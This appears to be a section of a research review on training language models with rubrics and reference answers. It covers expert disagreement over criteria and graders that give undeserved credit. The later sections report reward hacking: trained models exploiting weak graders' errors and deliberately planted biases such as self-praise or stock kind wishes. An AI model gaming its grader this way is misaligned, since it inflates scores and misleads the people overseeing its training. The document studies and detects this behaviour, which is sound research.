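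Shi and colleagues did not train on rubrics, so their results can't show whether rubrics or reference answers give the better reward. Their 60,000 model-written reference answers cost about $40 in total. When a strong model's answers are good enough, there is no need to pay experts to write reference answers, so using a rubric instead doesn't save that expense.

References may also work better than rubrics for specialized questions with definite answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) includes a reference answer for every legal question and reports that references significantly improve a model's choice between answers. It recommends using them whenever they are available, because statutes and precedents leave less room for different good answers. This paper also compares using a reference with using none, rather than with using a rubric.

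### Later head-to-head tests

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of reward on the same training data and got a very different result on HealthBench. It used a model to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on them with GRPO. The grader scored each answer by giving a plain rating, applying general criteria, comparing it with the reference answer, or applying the question's own rubric.

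| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| General criteria | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

On HealthBench, training with the reference answer scored 8.7 points higher than training with the question-specific rubric, which scored lower than even the plain rating. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so training on rubrics doesn't guarantee a high score on a rubric-based test.

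The rubric has the best average over all seven tests, and Li and colleagues emphasize how stable it is across tasks. But its lead over the reference answer comes almost entirely from IFEval, which checks explicit instructions about length, keywords and formatting. Without that test, the averages for all four rewards are within 0.8 points of each other, and general criteria are slightly ahead.

Li and colleagues explain the low IFEval score by saying that similarity to one target answer has little to do with following such instructions. This makes sense, but 10.5 is also far below the 39.4 that the same base model scored after only continued training on the source documents. Training against references seems to have made the model worse at following instructions than it could otherwise have been. Li and colleagues report only one score per reward, so it is hard to tell whether a second run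 would show the same damage.

Several differences, which nobody has yet tested separately, could explain why this HealthBench result contradicts the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained on HealthBench conversations, while only about 14% of the questions in *ARES* concern medicine and health. *ARES* also used a different grader and a weighted sum, which was the less successful of the two methods in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

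In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of turning an answer into criteria. In their method, a model writes eight answers to a health question, and a frozen copy of the starting model merges them into one. The copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the merged answer. GPT-4o checks each new answer against these criteria, and the reward is the share it meets. They compare this with a reward for which GPT-4o directly judges whether a new answer matches the merged one.

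Both rewards use the same merged answer, so neither contains more medical knowledge. The criteria gave better results than the direct judgments for all three models tested (4 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations. For two of the models, the criteria also worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Jayalath and colleagues think the direct judgments were too coarse to be reliable. If so, a finer scale, such as 1 to 10, might have narrowed the gap.

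HealthBench results from two studies favor rubrics made from an answer over comparison with an answer, while results from a third strongly favor comparison. The rubrics that outperformed comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Compute as Teacher* were all made from a complete answer, although in *Compute as Teacher* no person had to write it.

### Adding a rubric to a reference answer

Developers can also combine rubric scores and reference answers in one reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train a small model to rewrite search queries. They work at the investment company Vanguard and present the method as a way to use scarce expert time in finance, but they tested it on Natural Questions, a public collection of general factual questions.

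Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers reduced these explanations to four criteria that apply to every query: whether it keeps the original intent, names the key entities, is specific, and is well formed. A model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the weighted result $R_{\text{expert}}$ becomes part of the reward:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

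$R_{\text{retrieval}}$ measures how well the query finds passages containing the known answer, and $a$ is its share of the reward. This part of the reward requires a known answer for each question, although Bansal and colleagues describe the method as not needing one. Their experiment therefore tests a rubric used in addition to reference answers.

Their argument for finer scores applies to GRPO in general. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each answer succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward is

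$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard question with $p = 0.1$, all eight answers in a group get the same success-or-failure reward about 43% of the time. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Bansal and colleagues found that, before training, only 6.5% of groups had any differences in reward under a success-or-failure score. The finer retrieval score raised this share to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

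So most of the extra detail came from scoring retrieval by degrees, which needs no rubric. A 1–10 comparison with a reference answer can also distinguish degrees of quality. The rubric gave better guidance about which queries to prefer. The model trained with the retrieval score alone found an answer among the top three passages for 71.94% of questions, about the same as the 71.91% from searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on $a$.

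The improvement of about 2 points is roughly three standard errors on a test of 9,000 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Two other models, which graded the final answers without the rubric, also gave slightly higher ratings. The study's headline improvement of up to 6% is less informative because it compares the method with rewards that made search worse than leaving the question unchanged.

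In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly describe rubrics as a complement to rewards based on known answers. In one study they discuss, using known answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Expert writing can also guide a rubric when there is no reference answer to the particular question. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a rubric generator learns to write criteria that separate expert texts from a model's own attempts, and the model then trains on those criteria. The model got much better at writing sections of academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. According to the paper, the learned rubrics don't yet fully capture expert quality and may be biased toward the model that helped shape them.

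## Whether experts can put the quality of an answer into criteria

A rubric can contain only the criteria its author can state. Grading with one assumes that an expert can divide quality into separate properties, list them in advance, and measure overall quality by adding up points. Education researchers disputed this assumption long before anyone graded language models, because universities were already using rubrics for essays and projects.

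### Qualities that assessors recognize but don't list

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes problems university teachers have when they grade open-ended work with a fixed list of criteria. A teacher may judge an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can't explain the mismatch. At other times the teacher can name the quality responsible, but it isn't on the list, and counting it would break the promise to students that only the listed criteria matter. Teachers often respond by adjusting the scores on the criteria until the total matches the grade they believe is right.

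Sadler's explanation is that every list is only a sample of the possible criteria. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection assembled from published lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Sadler therefore proposes a demanding test, under which a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or construct an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. If the one-sentence reference answer for the boric acid rubric is excellent, the rubric fails the first half of this test, because that answer earns only 5 of 24 points.

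These observations come from conversations with academics, and Sadler doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. They also concern broad criteria that apply to every student's work. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" leaves much less to an assessor's intuition, and a developer who notices a missing criterion can add it. Sadler also excludes technical tasks where quality consists entirely of a few measurable properties, such as whether a method works and how efficient it is. Much of PaperBench is close to this kind of task. The objection is strongest for work whose parts have to fit together, such as a legal argument.

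A reference answer can convey qualities by example even if its author could not put them into words. A good legal memo, for instance, shows how far to pursue an issue, which risk to put first and when to commit to a position. A grader can compare a new memo with it and notice that the new one hedges on a point where the expert took a position. A rubric scores only the qualities that someone has written down as criteria, such as "takes a clear position on whether the clause is enforceable".

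However, a grader can't tell from an example alone which of its features matter. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam for which the graders had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. Fifteen or sixteen people graded each of 15 scripts on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. The graders clearly did not share a standard, even though they had the same reference answer. Nagl reports that a binding grading sheet narrows the spread.

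### Lawyers judge the same tasks with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* tests whether experts recognize differences in quality that their rubrics miss. It uses 30 tasks that former law-firm attorneys devised for the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

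The researchers needed answers whose order of quality did not depend on either grading method, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels. Each document was to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one document at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

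| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that match the intended order (a tie counts as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order, all lawyers combined | 91% | 57% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the combined judgments put the levels in the intended order on every task, and 0 means no relationship. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the gap between single judgments because combining many judgments magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the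 time. The correlations are therefore informative for a benchmark that pools many experts, but the first row is more relevant to someone who grades each answer once.

The rubrics did poorly because most criteria did not distinguish between the levels of quality. When the researchers compared two documents' points on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The criteria were still relevant. In five rubrics the researchers examined, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, most often completeness. A rubric like this can show that a memo covers an issue without measuring how well the memo reasons about it.

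All eight model graders tested showed the same pattern, matching the intended order more often when comparing documents than when scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when scoring. GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with the rubrics, at 42.7%, because of the criteria that deduct points for faults. On average, it gave excellent documents 0.9 more positive points than intermediate ones but deducted 1.1 more. Without deductions, it put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions changed little for the lawyers.

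### How much of the difference is length

Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. The share of judgments favoring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

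To estimate the contribution of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the shares preferring the excellent document before and after the reversal, $L$ is the effect of length, and $Q$ is the effect of everything else. Solving the equations gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original preference. If both documents were equally long, lawyers would choose the excellent one 57.0% of the time.

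That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the rubric scores come from documents of unequal length and the repeated comparisons left out pairs of good and intermediate documents. A preference for length also isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may analyze more of the problem. Still, much of the advantage of pairwise comparison could come from length, which anyone can judge without legal expertise.

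The results by experience also fit poorly with Sadler's explanation that comparisons capture experts' unspoken knowledge. If they did, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most from using comparisons instead of rubrics. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of comparisons and 55.5% of the pairs they scored with rubrics. For those with at least 20 years, the figures were 55.7% and 50.6%. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

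The intended order is uncertain because it reflects the quality the prompt asked for, which the model may not have delivered. When GPT-5.4 checked the documents, it preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. The researchers note that other rubrics might have done better and that the tasks cover only US commercial practice.

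*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that expert-written rubrics can fail to separate two answers when experts would rank one above the other. It doesn't show that a reference answer would have done better, because the lawyers compared two model-written documents and never saw one written by an expert.

### Why use rubrics anyway

A completed rubric shows which criteria a memo failed, whereas a lawyer's preference for another memo doesn't identify what was wrong with it. Nagl considers this decisive for exams. German law entitles candidates to be told the essential reasons for their grade, and a candidate can dispute a particular criterion more easily than an overall impression. Nagl acknowledges the *JudgmentBench* result but recommends rubrics as the default wherever someone may have to check the grading.

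Under the same law, examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong merely because they expected another. Rubrics make this rule harder to follow, and Nagl found no study that tests whether model graders with rubrics respect it. The same difficulty arises with a valid proof that doesn't match the marking scheme, except that lawyers may also disagree about whether the alternative is valid.

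Rubrics are also easier to reuse. Scoring $n$ documents with a rubric takes $n$ judgments, but comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. At the median times from *JudgmentBench*, comparison is faster for up to five documents, and the two methods take about the same time for six. For ten documents, comparing all 45 pairs would take 86 minutes, and scoring all ten with a rubric would take 47. Comparing only some of the pairs would save time, but every new document would still need new comparisons.

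Developers can also drop criteria that graders can't apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, have several model graders apply each criterion to a number of answers and calculate

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + a}{2 + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $a$ is the number on which all the graders agree. If they agree on 9 of 10 answers, $\hat{q}$ is 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on 4 of 10, it is 5/12, or 0.42. The method discards criteria below a chosen threshold and settles the remaining decisions by majority vote. On data from *JudgmentBench*, this raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

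Filtering makes the remaining scores more dependable, but it doesn't answer Sadler's objection. As Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it can't add a quality that the original list lacks. It could make the problem worse if the criteria that graders find hard to apply, such as those on judgment or nuance, are the ones that distinguish excellent work. Higher agreement on individual criteria also doesn't guarantee that the total score ranks better answers higher.

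### Physicians disagree about written criteria

Experts may apply the same written criterion differently. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a reply met one of HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion, nearly all of them judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

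This disagreement rate is worse than it appears because most judgments were positive. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the labels among its possible sources. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician accounts for only 2.4%, which means few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. The other 81.8% is specific to the case.

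They interpret this last part as noise in the physicians' judgments, but their model doesn't separate noise from real differences between replies. Some replies meet a criterion and others don't, and physicians often agree on which. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance between two physicians who judge the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement about the same reply therefore still makes up most of the variance, about 60%.

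Better-chosen criteria would probably remove little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences between criteria explain only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the statistical model. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no pair of medical specialties with significantly different disagreement rates. Physicians mostly agreed on replies that were clearly good or bad and split on borderline ones, but this is partly true by definition because the measure of quality came from the same labels.

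Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question well, but they have more trouble when they must guess the patient's circumstances.

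Adding the missing details to the conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criteria would. But the analysis didn't hold the criterion constant across the three groups, so harder criteria could account for some of the gap. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it isn't known how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

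HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. One couldn't expect more agreement from these labels, because when two physicians give opposite verdicts, the grader must contradict one of them. But this agreement isn't strong evidence that the grader is accurate.

### More specific criteria in law and finance

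Experts agreed more often when grading with the criteria in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance. The 182 professionals who wrote its 19,356 criteria had to make each one objective, limit it to a single point and include all the information needed to apply it. When two experts graded replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions, their kappa was 0.589. Three model graders agreed with the experts about as closely, with kappas from 0.535 to 0.605.

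These rules probably explain some of the gap between 0.589 and HealthBench's roughly 0.36. Each *PRBench* criterion applies to one question, while each HealthBench consensus criterion has to fit hundreds of conversations. The fields, replies and graders also differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

A criterion can also become easier to apply by measuring something less important. One *PRBench* question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without forced sales. Its rubric gives 10 points, the highest weight, for at least three numerical early-warning triggers. Two experts can easily agree on whether a reply contains three triggers, but the count doesn't measure whether those triggers would be useful. A reply with three poor triggers gets all 10 points, while one with two well-chosen triggers gets none.

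Akyürek and colleagues also asked experts to review criteria for tasks they had not written, and the reviewers endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant. Experts thus accept each other's criteria much more readily than they agree on whether a reply meets them, although the 93.9% is not corrected for chance agreement. The figure also covers only the criteria that were listed, and a reviewer who approves them one by one may never notice what is missing. *PRBench* instructs its writers to cover every aspect of a perfect response in 10 to 30 criteria, which Sadler would consider impossible for most open-ended work.

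### Clearer wording without closer agreement with people

If graders disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, rewriting it should help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this in October with five model graders from three companies. Han and Kim divided each rubric into small clauses, found the ones the graders disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human grades. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

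The graders then scored news summaries from SummEval, a collection that experts had rated for qualities such as coherence. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. But agreement with the experts didn't improve. Kendall's tau between the graders' average score and the experts' changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

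Rewriting the criteria did not detectably improve either kind of agreement on HealthBench, but this was a weak test because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the graded items. Results on a collection of everyday dialogues also fell short of the effect size Han and Kim had set in advance.

Their explanation is that disagreement shows where a clause has several readings, but not which one the human raters had in mind. The editor picks a reading, and the graders converge on it even if it is wrong. A clause can also mislead a grader. For example, one HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

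Model graders can also agree for reasons unrelated to the wording. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a fast classifier that returns only probabilities. On all seven datasets where most criteria have several levels, the graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

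This weakens the case for judging a criterion's quality by how much graders agree on it, as *CalibratedRubric* does. Its filter did improve agreement with people, but discarding a disputed criterion only removes difficult decisions from the score, and rewriting it requires someone to choose the correct reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to the raters to decide what those clauses should mean. If an expert wrote the rubric, a developer could also ask the expert, though Han and Kim's experiment did not test this.

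## Graders that credit criteria an answer does not meet

A grader that misjudges one criterion in ten may be good enough for a benchmark, where its errors affect all models in roughly the same way. The same error rate is a bigger problem in training, because a model can learn to trigger the grader's mistakes. Tests on fixed answers, such as the one for PaperBench's grader, can't show how often this happens. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore trained the same model with a weak grader and with a strong one, and had three stronger models check the credit it received.

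### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection whose criteria are written by models, so these runs don't test expert-written rubrics directly.

The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run. The panel, which took no part in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit. In science, it made that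 error in 19.8% of its judgments and withheld deserved credit in 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions.

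An invented question about a sprained ankle shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Says to seek care if the ankle can't bear weight | 4 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains how long to apply ice | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Describes how to wrap the ankle | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
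| Names two recovery exercises | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |

The first criterion doesn't count because its credit isn't new. The other four have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects the credit for ice and for exercises, which have a combined weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. If rejection required only a majority, the panel would also reject the credit for wrapping, and the rate would be 60%.

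The rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of all the model's points are undeserved. The rate can also rise while the amount of undeserved credit stays the same, if the model stops improving and deserved new credit becomes rare. It is best read alongside the scores.

### What happened during training

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Greater capability did not prevent the problem, since the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model also started near 39% in medicine under the weak grader and rose by about 25 points.

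The scores changed in a similar way. In the medical run with the weak grader, the training reward kept rising, but the score from the panel went from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench, whose rubrics the model had not trained on, gave the same picture:

| Training step | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
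| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Under the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its own scores). The 1.5-point drop is small for a test of 1,000 conversations, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But all five later checkpoints scored below the peak, and the two runs ended almost 4 points apart. The model trained with the weak grader still finished well above its starting score, at least when scored by a grader with a rubric.

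The results for the strong grader are harder to interpret because the panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with about 3,200 judgments by medical experts and a similar number by science experts. On a version of F1 that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and the strong grader scored 80. Since the strong grader was about as accurate as the models checking it, some of the 15–28% of its new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

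The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, 4 to 6 points below the strong one. Despite this small gap, the run that used the strong grader kept improving, while the run that used the weak one got worse.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One criterion requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below fail this criterion in these three ways.

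| Error | Answer that wrongly gets credit | Why it fails | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader counts part of the criterion as the whole | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy." | It leaves out the dilution | 36.0% |
| The grader counts something implied as stated | "Hemoglobin concentration often falls in pregnancy, even though the body makes more red cells." | A reader could infer the rest, but the answer doesn't state it | 34.6% |
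| The grader counts a related topic as the exact claim | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy to support the baby." | It doesn't compare plasma with red cells | 29.4% |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both graders' errors, and those shares changed little during training. Peng and colleagues found that frontier models from 2026 also credit partial evidence when they grade research reports and coding work. These models sometimes make the opposite mistake and require something the criterion doesn't, such as particular wording.

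Graders can give undeserved credit even when physicians wrote the criteria. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. With either grader, the training reward rose while the score given by three stronger models fell.

GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training, removing everything that could satisfy the criterion and leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the share of credited answers by only 11 points more than removing generic statements did. Some of the original answers had probably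 never met the criterion, since the grader's verdict was the only evidence that they did.

### Writing criteria that are harder to misread

The most common source of errors, with 32.9% of cases, was a criterion that joined two requirements when the answer met only one. This happened even though the grading instructions in these experiments told the grader to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion. An expert can prevent the error by writing two criteria, one for the change in plasma and one for the dilution.

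Splitting a criterion is a problem when the connection between its parts matters. An answer could meet both halves by mentioning partial correction in one paragraph and the danger of overcorrection in another, without explaining that the first prevents the second. If the explanation is important, it needs its own criterion, which makes the rubric longer and takes more work to write.

The verb in a criterion can affect whether a grader credits content that a reply only implies. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient who has had a stent inserted asks how often to go for checkups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives, but the grader gives credit to a reply that mentions only that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon point out that wording the criterion as "considers the patient's location" makes this error more likely,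 while "asks for the patient's location" describes an action that either appears in the reply or doesn't.

If a grader might credit an answer for mentioning a related topic, the expert can state the exact claim required and add a near miss that should not count. The expert could also write a few near-miss answers and check whether the grader rejects them before training. A quick way to make such an answer is to delete the required content from a good one, as Fan and Yoon did.

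There is less evidence that better wording improves the trained model. Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training, and it revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.0% for accuracy on HealthBench's difficult conversations, compared with 10.6% after ordinary GRPO on the original rubrics. But a fresh copy of the model trained on the finished rubrics scored only 9.0%, barely above the untrained model's 8.8%. This result gives no sign that clearer criteria are enough. It isn't a clean test of wording, though, because the finished rubrics also had new weights suited to the mistakes of a model late in training, and each figure comes from a single run.

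Instructions to the grader can help or hurt, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that told graders to credit a criterion only if the answer met it explicitly and completely. In coding tasks, the prompt raised the accuracy of the weaker grader, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points but lowered the accuracy of the stronger one, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2 points. Accuracy in those tasks also fell, often by 10 points or more, when a grader judged four or five criteria at once instead of one at a time. The difference was much smaller for research reports. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judging criteria separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

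### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the model being trained. At each checkpoint, the model receives a question together with its rubric and writes 10 answers. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is for the same model with and without the rubric:

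$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

Both logarithms are averages over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the model answers almost as it would with the rubric.

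The answers the model writes with the rubric in its prompt are a useful target because the untrained model could already follow most of the criteria when it saw them. In medicine, the panel gave it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without. Training that teaches the model to satisfy the criteria narrows this gap by making its ordinary answers more like those it writes with the rubric. The gap stops closing when the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead.

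In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward didn't indicate this peak, since it was still at or near its highest value at the end of every run. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. However, the gap can't identify which criteria the grader is misjudging, and it can't reveal a rubric gap because the rubric is the standard it is measured against.

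### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a grader has or when the model discovered them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this uncertainty by planting the weakness themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds two scores together:

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

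$r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second grader finds a planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, kind wishes, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of tasks with detailed instructions. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly widened the gap between the two rewards and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

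| Training data | Planted feature | Association with good answers | Hacking began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kind wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Praise for itself | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for itself | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

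The third column is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means good and bad answers contained the feature equally often, and a lower value means good answers contained it less often. Within each data set, the model exploited features sooner when they were more common in good answers, presumably because ordinary training was already reinforcing them. This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. No hacking appeared in the two remaining settings, kind wishes on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

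Without a planted feature, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. It raised the score on IFBench, the instruction-following test used for VerInstruct, from 31.7 to 33.3. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained without a planted feature, and four scored lower than the untrained model. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both data sets, so a few hundred steps without trouble don't prove that a grader is safe.

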